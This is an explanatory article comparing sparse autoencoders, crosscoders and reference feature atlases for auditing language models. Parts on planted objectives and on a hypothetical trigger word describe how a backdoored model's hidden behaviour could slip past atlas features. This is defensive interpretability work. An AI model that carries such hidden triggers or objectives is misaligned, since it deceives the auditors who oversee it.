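# Comparing features across language models: what sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and shared atlases give an auditor

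## Background: features, dictionaries and the questions an audit asks

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To get from the text to the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for. A common method is to break the lists into *features*, patterns that each respond to one kind of content, such as Korean text or requests to write a phishing email. A set of features learned from a model is called a *dictionary*.

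Safety auditors use features to look for the internal cause of a model's behavior. An auditor examining several models also has to compare features between them, and can do so with three kinds of feature dictionary. A sparse autoencoder covers one model, a crosscoder usually covers two jointly, and a reference atlas covers a whole group. Wu and Che (2026) proposed the atlas in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* so that auditors could reuse one set of interpreted features on each new model.

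### Activations and the residual stream

Every model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its *activation*. The length of that vector is the model's *width*, which is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A layer adds its output to the vector it receives. If $x^{(l)}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, and $o_k^{(l)}$ are the outputs of that layer's components, then

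$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \sum_k o_k^{(l)}.$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a university research group, trace the idea to Anthropic's post "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". Later layers take their input from the sum, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed about a token so far. Wu and Che take their activations from it at 60% of each model's depth.

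### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to interpret a vector is to look at one number at a time. In parts of a network where each number passes through its own activation function, researchers call the numbers neurons. Some neurons have an obvious meaning, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this one, which respond to several unrelated things, are called *polysemantic*.

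One explanation, called *superposition*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with each concept corresponding to a direction in activation space that may involve many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent four times out of five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

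Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers on each neighbour with strength cos 72°, or about 0.31. The network can filter out this interference as long as few features are active together. Interference is much easier to keep small in higher dimensions, because although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

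Elhage and colleagues were cautious about generalising from a toy network, and polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even without any superposition.

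### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, an activation $x$ should be roughly a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength on this token and $b$ is a constant offset. Finding the strengths means recovering a long list from a shorter one, which is possible only because most of the strengths are zero.

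A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions and the strengths together. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first formula is the *encoder*. It gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and the ReLU function turns negative scores into zero. The result $z$ is the *code*, the list of feature strengths. The second formula is the *decoder*, which multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

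$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths times a constant $\lambda$, and it keeps the code sparse.

A small example shows what the L1 penalty does. Suppose a model has width 2 and its dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no offsets. At least two codes reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly: (3, 4, 0), which uses the first two features, and (0, 0, 5), which uses only the third. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the feature strengths add up to 7 in the first code and 5 in the second, so the L1 penalty favours the second, which has only one active feature.

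The penalty also distorts that code. With $\lambda = 1$ and only the last feature active at strength $z$, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 4.5$ rather than 5, so the autoencoder reconstructs (2.7, 3.6). This underestimate is called *shrinkage*. Gao and colleagues devised a test for it that keeps the features the autoencoder selected and re-fits only their strengths. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, re-fitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by nearly a quarter on average.

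*TopK* selection removes the penalty. The encoder scores all features, keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder in the example scores each feature by its overlap with the activation, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exact. In the re-fitting test, the average strength in a TopK autoencoder did not change.

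TopK gives every token the same number of features, however little content the token has. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens, one with scores 9, 8 and 7 and the other with 3, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores overall, which are 9, 8, 7 and 3. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. On GPT-2 Small, the method used a single feature for some tokens and more than 80 for others. Wu and Che train their atlases with BatchTopK.

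Real dictionaries are far larger than the example. Bricken and colleagues focused on one that splits 512 neurons into 4,096 features, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. In dictionaries this large, many features may go *dead*, meaning they stop activating. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures, and cut the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

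### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers usually score a dictionary by the variance it leaves out. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

The sums run over tokens, and FVE is the *fraction of variance explained*. A score that doesn't subtract the average activation can look much better than FVU on the same reconstruction. In the example with shrinkage, the squared error is 0.25. If the average activation is (0, 0), that token's ratio of error to variance is 0.25/25, or 0.01. If the average is (3, 3), the ratio is 0.25/1, or 0.25.

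Low FVU does not guarantee that a dictionary has kept what the model uses. To check, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the real activation, let the model finish its computation and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p$ gives the original probabilities and $q$ those after the replacement. It is zero if nothing changes. If a model gave two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the replacement shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

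The two measures can rank dictionaries differently. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a separate SAE for each of four small models:

| Model | FVE (higher is better) | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.838 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.807 | 0.399 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.812 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.868 | 0.246 |

Gemma has the best reconstruction, but replacing activations with their reconstructions disturbs Qwen's predictions least. The choice of baseline can also mislead. Gao and colleagues report that their GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on a common scale where zero is the performance of a model with its residual stream wiped out. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

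Good scores on both measures don't guarantee that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every activation perfectly without helping to explain any of them.

### Steering, ablation and LoRA

A feature that is active whenever a model refuses a request may cause the refusal or merely accompany it. Interventions help to tell these apart. *Ablation* removes feature $j$'s contribution from the activation $h$, and *steering* adds a chosen amount $\gamma$ of its direction:

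$$\text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - z_j d_j, \qquad \text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \gamma d_j .$$

In the two-dimensional example, ablating the last feature at its true strength, 5, changes (3, 4) to (0, 0), and steering with $\gamma = 2$ changes (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). Both edits apply to the real activation, so they leave in place whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so Wu and Che also run each intervention on unrelated prompts.

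Auditors can test their tools on a model with a known fault, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can create one by training relatively few parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the numbers in a weight matrix $W$, whereas LoRA freezes $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The model then computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 8 reduces the number of trained values from about 16.8 million to 65,536. Wu and Che use LoRA to plant objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and then check whether an audit finds them.

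### The auditor's question

Suppose a new model refuses requests unevenly across social groups, or keeps steering political answers towards public order. Wu and Che's question for the auditor is whether the behaviour is generic, meaning shared across the model's family, or specific to this model. The answer affects the remedy. If all models behave this way, the cause may lie in the web text they have in common. If only one family does, that suggests a cause in its developer's data or training methods. If only one model does, someone may have trained a hidden objective into it.

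Running the same prompts on every model can show how the models differ, but only in behaviours that the auditor has thought to test. An alternative is to compare the models' internal features, which researchers call *model diffing*. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares this to software review, where engineers read what has changed since the last version instead of the whole program.

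Raw activations are a poor basis for comparing models, partly because the vectors often differ in length. The five models in Wu and Che's study have widths of 3,584 or 4,096, and those in Ognev and colleagues' study have widths of 2,048 or 1,152, so an auditor may not even be able to subtract one model's activations from another's.

Even if two models had the same width, coordinate 17 in one would have no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other. The reason, as Elhage and colleagues explain, is that multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix $M$ and applying $M^{-1}$ before the next weights changes the numbers in every coordinate without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates in real models do have some special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm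 commonly used to train them. But this does not make coordinates comparable between models. When Ognev and colleagues matched each coordinate with its best-correlated partner in another model, the median correlation was only 0.14.

The typical length of an activation vector also varies by three orders of magnitude across their four models, so a joint analysis without rescaling would mostly describe the model with the longest vectors.

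A linear map fitted between two models avoids some of these obstacles. Ognev and colleagues used such maps to predict one model's activations from another's with an average FVE of 0.61, which suggests that the models have a good deal in common. But a map only turns one unlabelled vector into another, so it gives the auditor no list of concepts to check.

### Aligning text across tokenizers

Any comparison, with or without a dictionary, also needs to know which activations belong together. Tokenizers cut the same text in different places, so the tenth token in one model may cover different words from the tenth token in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve this by matching the text itself. Their example is the year 1989, which one model holds as a single token and another as "198" and "9":

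1. The algorithm compares the next token from each model. "1989" and "198" do not match.
2. It extends the shorter piece by one token. "198" and "9" together make "1989", which matches.
3. It keeps one activation per model, taken at the last token of the matching span: "1989" in one model and "9" in the other.

The last step assumes that the vector at "9" also carries information about "198". This is plausible, since a model's attention mechanism lets each token draw on earlier ones, but Jiralerspong and Bricken describe it as a hope. In practice the assumption seldom matters much. When Ognev and colleagues extended the method to four models, 93% of the matches involved just one token from each. Wu and Che instead match tokens by intersecting the character positions that each model's tokens cover.

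Alignment rarely fails, but the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested two pairs of models on 1,000 texts and fully aligned over 99% of them. Seven of the eight or nine failures per pair were chat transcripts, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks, and many audits are about chat. Ognev and colleagues aligned 99.92% of their text chunks. Seven of their nine failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, although their corpus was almost entirely English, so an auditor working with text in those languages should expect a considerably higher failure rate.

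## The three tools and what each one outputs

A sparse autoencoder, a pairwise crosscoder and a reference atlas each consist of an encoder and one or more decoders. They differ in which models supply the activations and in how much an auditor can reuse for a new model.

Let $h_m$ be the activation of model $m$ on a given token, $z$ the code, $D_m$ the decoder for model $m$, and $d_{m,j}$ the direction of feature $j$ in that decoder. Without the constant offsets, an SAE for model $m$ is

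$$z = E(h_m), \qquad \hat{h}_m = D_m z.$$

Only one model appears in these formulas. If an auditor trains one SAE on Llama and another on Qwen, both dictionaries have a feature 500, but the two features are unrelated. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) wanted to follow grammatical features through a model's training. They used crosscoders because separate SAEs for each saved version of the model would have ruled out direct comparison.

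### The pairwise crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in October 2024, at first for the layers of a single model. A feature that persists through many layers turns up again in each layer's SAE, whereas a crosscoder can represent it once. They then applied the same idea to two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had finetuned it, using a dictionary of one million features. For models 1 and 2, the crosscoder is

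$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_1 + W_2 h_2 + b), \qquad \hat{h}_1 = D_1 z + b_1, \qquad \hat{h}_2 = D_2 z + b_2 .$$

A crosscoder has separate encoder weights for each model, but it adds the two models' contributions before applying ReLU, so each token gets one shared code. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from the code. Suppose feature $j$ has strength 2, with direction (1, 0) in model 1 and (0, 0.5, 0) in model 2. It adds (2, 0) to model 1's reconstruction and (0, 1, 0) to model 2's. The models can have different widths, and the feature can have a different direction in each, but its number and strength are the same in both.

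Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert h_m - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_m \lVert d_{m,j} \rVert .$$

The penalty multiplies each strength by the lengths of the feature's directions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling every length.

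Adding up the lengths model by model also affects which features the crosscoder learns. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 (times $\lambda$) whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature of strength 1 or a separate feature of strength 1 for each model. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, the shared feature's penalty would be only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and training would favor merging features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version of the penalty does not produce features exclusive to one model.

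Jiralerspong and Bricken use BatchTopK instead of the penalty. This should also favour sharing, because a shared feature takes up one of the limited places in the code, while two separate features take up two.

### The reference atlas

Wu and Che train an atlas on a panel of $n$ models:

$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(E(h_1, \dots, h_n)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i = D_i z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{FVU}(h_i, D_i z).$$

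The encoder takes activations from every panel model and produces one code, and each model has its own decoder. The loss uses the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which keeps models with long activation vectors from dominating training. After training, Wu and Che label the features, store the text that activates each one most strongly, and freeze the dictionary.

Their experiments use five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. To test the method on models not used in training, they trained two atlases on four models each, leaving Mistral out of Atlas A and Qwen out of Atlas B.

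Each atlas has 65,536 features, learned from activations at 60% depth on 150 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. Wu and Che suggest a budget of 100 to 200 active features per token for dictionaries of this size. The loss, which adds up the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for the four models, fell from about 4.0 to 0.60 for Atlas A and 0.75 for Atlas B, or about 0.15 and 0.19 per model. On separate documents, with FVU measured per dimension, the panel models scored between 0.31 and 0.53. These scores are not directly comparable with the loss, but they are a better guide to how the atlas performs on new text.

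The training text may matter for audits. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on equal parts web text and chat, while Wu and Che trained their atlases only on web text. Wu and Che audit the models' answers to prompts, but their atlases were less likely to include features that a model uses mainly in conversation.

### Attaching a target

To audit a new model, the auditor attaches it to the frozen atlas:

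1. Run every panel model on neutral text and compute the code for each token with the frozen encoder.
2. Run the target on the same text and match its activations $h_\star$ to the codes.
3. Fit a target decoder $D_\star$ that minimises $\mathrm{FVU}(h_\star, D_\star z)$.

The last step is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Suppose an atlas has two features and the target has width 2. On one token the code is (2, 0) and the target's activation is (2, 2). On another the code is (0, 3) and the activation is (0, 3). Without the penalty, the regression gives the directions (1, 1) and (0, 1), which fit both tokens exactly. If a later token has the code (1, 1), the decoder predicts an activation of (1, 2). If the actual activation is (1, 5), the remainder is (0, 3). The residual dictionary is trained on remainders like this one.

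A linear decoder for a target of width 4,096 has 65,536 × 4,096 entries, or about 268 million. In one of the audits with planted objectives, Wu and Che fitted it on 52,622 tokens. This is fewer than the 65,536 features, so the data alone cannot determine the decoder, and the solution also depends on the ridge penalty. A feature that never fires on the attachment text gets a direction of zero, even if the target uses that feature elsewhere.

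### Four outputs in an audit report

Wu and Che compare the tools by four outputs that an auditor might want for a new target:

| Output | SAE | Pairwise crosscoder | Reference atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | New for each model | New for each pair | Written once and reused |
| Decoder support | No comparison | Target and one reference model | Target and every panel model |
| Coordinates | Separate for each model | Separate for each pair | One list of features for all models |
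| Features outside the reference | No reference to compare with | Features with a much longer direction in the target, picked out after training | A separate residual dictionary |

**Labels** describe what features respond to. Feature 60332 in Atlas A, for example, has a label about phishing, tracking, spreading rumours and other harmful requests. One of the texts that activate it most is "phishing email to steal passwords". An auditor who attaches a new model to Atlas A can reuse this record, though Wu and Che still treat the label as a hypothesis to test. But features in the residual dictionary need new labels at every audit.

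**Decoder support** indicates how strongly each model's decoder uses a feature. For feature 60332, the values are 0.74 for OLMo, 0.59 for Llama, 0.49 for Mistral (the target), 0.46 for Gemma and 0.13 for Qwen. If these values are comparable between models, an auditor could report that Mistral's use of the feature is ordinary for this group and Qwen's is unusually weak. A pairwise crosscoder of Mistral and Qwen would show a large gap, but the auditor could not tell from it which model was the exception.

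**Coordinates** are the numbered features. Feature 60332 is the same entry in every audit that uses Atlas A, so an auditor can compare reports on different targets line by line. Feature 60332 in Atlas B is unrelated, and Wu and Che never compare feature numbers between the two atlases. They audit Mistral with Atlas A and Qwen with Atlas B, so their two main audits do not share a coordinate system.

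**Features outside the reference** support the claim that the target does something the other models do not. An auditor with only an SAE may find a suspicious feature but cannot tell whether other models have it too. With a standard crosscoder, the auditor compares the lengths of each feature's two directions and chooses a cutoff. Jiralerspong and Bricken's variant reserves some features for each model before training, which removes the need for a cutoff. An atlas needs no cutoff either, because a feature's presence in the residual dictionary marks it as something the panel failed to rebuild.

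In Wu and Che's template, an audit report includes the claim, the dictionary that the features came from, the evidence from features, behaviour and interventions, and the scope (the panel, the audit text, the layer and any open caveats). A report on any feature outside the reference needs to name the panel, because a different panel might have rebuilt that feature.

### The atlas is a frozen crosscoder

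The atlas formulas are the same as those of a crosscoder with more than two models, apart from the details of the loss. Lindsey and colleagues noted that a crosscoder can cover any number of models given enough computing power, and trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on three versions of a model at once, such as Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Wu and Che describe the original crosscoder penalty as compatible with their method. Their addition comes after training, when they freeze the dictionary and attach new models to it.

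Their comparison therefore combines two changes, because the atlas covers a panel of models instead of a pair and the auditor reuses it instead of retraining. An auditor could make either change alone. For example, the formulas allow freezing a two-model crosscoder and fitting a decoder for a third model. The labels would carry over, and the result would be an atlas with a panel of two.

Even a single SAE can serve as a reusable reference. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call the repeated work of interpreting each new model a "transparency tax". To avoid it, they align each new model to one labelled SAE, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They run the new model and Gemma on 500,000 short texts and record each feature's highest value in each text, so they don't have to match tokens between the models. They then fit a linear map between the two sets of values.

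The best of Puri and colleagues' five mapping methods allows only rotations and reflections. To test it, they gave it example texts for each of 454 features in one layer of Llama and checked how high it ranked the correct feature. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where 1 means first place every time. They estimate that reuse cuts the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100.

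So the need to relabel everything comes from how auditors usually use SAEs and crosscoders, and they could avoid it without a panel. The panel adds a basis for calling a feature common or unusual. With Gemma as the only reference, a feature that the target lacks might be peculiar to Gemma.

Training a dictionary on more models can make it worse at reconstructing each model's activations. Ognev and colleagues trained an ordinary crosscoder on four models as a baseline. Its average FVE was 0.574, compared with 0.831 for separate SAEs, and its FVE for Gemma was 0.233. Their own shared dictionary reached 0.803 with features selected separately for each model, so much of the loss seems to come from how the ordinary crosscoder works rather than from sharing a dictionary.

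### The code comes from the panel

An SAE computes its code from the target's activations, and a pairwise crosscoder uses activations from the target and one other model. The atlas encoder takes activations only from the panel, so an auditor who uses the atlas on a set of prompts must run every panel model on them. If the audit covers the target's answers, the panel models must process those answers too.

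An active atlas feature is also weaker evidence about the target than an active SAE feature. Suppose an auditor prompts a target for a phishing email, and feature 60332 is active with strength 3. The strength would be 3 for any target given the same text, even one with no concept of phishing, because the same panel models process the prompt each time. Wu and Che acknowledge that "Prompt-active alone is not enough." They count an active feature as evidence about the target only if the target's decoder supports it, it corresponds to the behaviour under investigation, or an intervention on it has an effect.

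Decoder support is the weakest of these conditions. The auditor fits the target's decoder on neutral text before the audit, so each feature's direction is the same on every prompt. The product $z_j d_{\star,j}$ combines the panel's response to the current prompt with a direction fitted to the target on that neutral text, so it doesn't depend on what the target computed on the current prompt.

Suppose a target model treats phishing requests the way the panel models do, except when the prompt contains a secret code word. If the code word never occurs in the attachment text and means nothing to the panel models, the atlas features will look the same with or without it. The analysis uses the target's own activation only in the remainder, $h_\star - D_\star z$, so any internal sign of the trigger has to appear there.

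The same caution applies to Wu and Che's comparison of 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones for each target. With both Mistral and Qwen, the atlas features that stood out were about public order, civil liberties, media regulation and elections. The panel models would respond to these topics in any political text, so the result is good evidence that the labels fit the text but weak evidence about how Mistral or Qwen represents politics.

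Some interventions also depend on the panel. Ablation needs the feature's strength at every token the target writes, so the panel has to run alongside the target. Steering needs only the feature's direction, so once the auditor has fitted the decoder, only the target has to run. Wu and Che's experiments use fixed directions of this kind.

### Giving the target its own encoder

Other shared dictionaries avoid running the panel during an audit. Ognev and colleagues argue that using a shared dictionary should require only the model of interest, and they fit both an encoder and a decoder for each new model while the dictionary stays frozen. They also tried Wu and Che's decoder-only attachment on their own dictionary. The figures below give the variance that each approach explained, as a share of what a dedicated SAE for that model explained:

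| New model | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.795 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.881 | 0.972 |

This tests decoder-only attachment, not Wu and Che's atlas, which has different models and training. The lower scores are also partly intentional. A decoder that receives only the panel's code cannot rebuild anything peculiar to the target, and Wu and Che want the residual dictionary to capture those peculiarities. But the loss is substantial for an auditor who wants to describe the target faithfully in shared features.

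In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) similarly give each model an encoder and a decoder that connect it to a shared activation space, and they use a single SAE on that space for all models. When they added OLMo-2-7B after training, about 60% of the features active in either OLMo or an earlier model were active in both, which was about the same as the overlap between the earlier models.

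Connecting OLMo took little data. Kim and colleagues tested the connection by using one model's activation to find the same text among another model's activations. The right text came first about 89% of the time with 3,000 matched text positions, and 99.6% of the time with 10,000. But they had already screened the models for compatibility. The models they kept scored at least 90% on the screening test, and those they rejected scored 5% or less. The model an auditor needs to examine may be one of the incompatible ones.

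When the target has its own encoder, its code depends on what the target computed. But both methods train that encoder to agree with the existing models. In Ognev and colleagues' method, it learns from the features that the existing models select, and in Kim and colleagues' method, it learns to match those models' average position in the shared space. So when the target activates the same features as the existing models, some of the agreement comes from this training.

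### What each new target requires

The work for a new target depends on what the auditor can reuse:

| Tool | Train or fit | Label | Run on the audit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | A full dictionary | All features | The target |
| Pairwise crosscoder | A full dictionary for each pair | All features | The target and one reference model |
| Reference atlas | A linear decoder and a smaller residual dictionary | Residual features | The target and the whole panel |

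Jiralerspong and Bricken report that, for one pair of models, collecting activations for 100 million matched tokens took about 24 hours on three H100 graphics processors, and training the crosscoder took another 24 hours on one. Interpreting the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus. Comparing a target with four reference models this way would take about 384 processor-hours and two million queries, and would leave the auditor with four unrelated dictionaries.

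Their crosscoder has 131,072 features, so they used about four queries per feature. At the same rate, labelling an atlas of 65,536 features would take about 250,000 queries, but it would only need to be done once. Labelling Wu and Che's residual dictionaries, which have 4,096 or 8,192 features, would add roughly 16,000 or 31,000 queries to each audit.

The atlas takes less labeling and training for each target but more compute to run, since every token of audit text has to pass through five models instead of one or two. An auditor who gives every target the same prompts can store and reuse most of the panel's computation on those prompts, but not on the answers, which differ from target to target. A modified copy of a model also counts as a new target. Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models and fitted a new decoder for each of the six combinations.

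The auditor must also keep the panel models, because the frozen encoder works only with their activations. Attaching a target does not add it to the panel, so later targets are still compared only with the original models. To add newer models to the panel, the auditor would have to train a new atlas and label its features from scratch.

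## When two models can be said to share a feature

To call a behaviour common to a family of models, an auditor has to decide that a feature in one model corresponds to a feature in another. A crosscoder or atlas builds in this correspondence because all the models share one code. With separate SAEs, the auditor has to look for matching features after training. In both cases, "the same feature" can mean at least four things.

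### Four criteria

Suppose two models process the same text. On token $t$, a feature in one model has strength $a_t$ and a feature in the other has strength $b_t$.

| Criterion | What it requires | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens | Both features are active in the same places | Tokens where both are active, divided by tokens where at least one is |
| Correlated strengths | The strengths rise and fall together | Pearson correlation |
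| Same meaning | One description fits both features, including on new text | Judgement by a person or a language model |
| Same effect | Ablation or steering changes both models' outputs in the same way | Change in the scores of possible next tokens |

The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average strengths. It is 1 if the strengths move together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

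Two features can be active on the same tokens even if one is strongest where the other is weakest. Suppose both are active on the same four tokens, with strengths 4, 3, 2, 1 in one model and 1, 2, 3, 4 in the other. The overlap is perfect, but the correlation on those tokens is −1. If the text has 96 more tokens where both features are inactive, the correlation over the whole text is 0.66, because the shared zeros count as agreement. A moderate correlation over a whole text can therefore hide a perfect negative correlation on the tokens where the features are active.

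Milder disagreement of this kind is common among complex features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Universality* that such pairs usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and that the two features shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. In one pair, with a correlation below 0.4, one feature responded to kinds of intellectual works and the other to words about books, videos and events.

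Correlated features can also differ in meaning. Suppose one feature responds to Korean and another to any text in a non-Latin script. If Korean is the only such script in the test text, the two features may have a correlation of 1, but only the second would respond to a page of Japanese. Two features can also have the same meaning but never be active together, for example if one activates on the last token of a person's name and the other activates one token later.

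The difference between what a feature represents and what it does matters most in an audit. For example, two models might both have a feature for phishing requests, but it could trigger a refusal in the first model and only help the second stay on topic. The feature's labels and activations would match across the models, but ablating it would make only the first model less safe.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined this gap using features that each respond to a single word, so there is little doubt about what each feature means. They ablated each feature and checked how highly the model still ranked the word, reading its predictions directly from the same layer. In Gemma-3-1B, the word stayed within about twice its old rank for 91% of the features from GemmaScope SAEs and 68% of those from BatchTopK SAEs. They also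 compared 627 pairs of features for the same words in two Gemma models and found that ablating the BatchTopK feature tended to disturb later layers more.

So the effect of a feature depends partly on the dictionary, even within one model. Cho and colleagues report a larger contrast with a third family of dictionaries, LlamaScope, where the figure was 96–98%. But they measured that figure in Llama and DeepSeek models, so differences between the models may account for some of the contrast.

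The layer also matters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives features in two Gemma models an input score, for how well they reflect the tokens that activate them, and an output score, for how well they reflect the tokens they promote. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third had the opposite pattern. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Wu and Che use a layer at 60% depth, which is in that middle range, so an auditor who sees two features respond to the same text there should not assume that they affect the output in the same way.

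### Matching features after training

The most general way to match two SAEs is by activation correlation. The auditor runs both models on the same text, correlates every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other, and keeps the most strongly correlated partner for each. This works even if the models have different widths, but it needs matched tokens and a lot of text. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models with the same tokenizer, and used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about twice in such a sample, too rarely for a reliable correlation.

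Another way is to compare decoder directions by their cosine,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This needs no text, but both directions must belong to the same activation space. That holds for two SAEs on the same layer of one model. It does not hold for Llama and Qwen, whose vectors differ in length.

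Whichever measure the auditor uses, two features may have the same best partner. The *Hungarian algorithm* avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose SAEs A and B have three features each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.65. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.10. A3 is paired with B3 only because no other feature is left. Researchers also set a cutoff, usually 0.7, to exclude such pairs, so A and B share two features and A3 has no match.

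Neither kind of matching tests how a feature affects the model's output. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) comes closer by replacing a feature with its supposed match from another SAE and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. Its experiments match features between layers of one model, where the substitution is straightforward. To run this check between models, an auditor would first have to translate the feature's direction from one activation space to the other.

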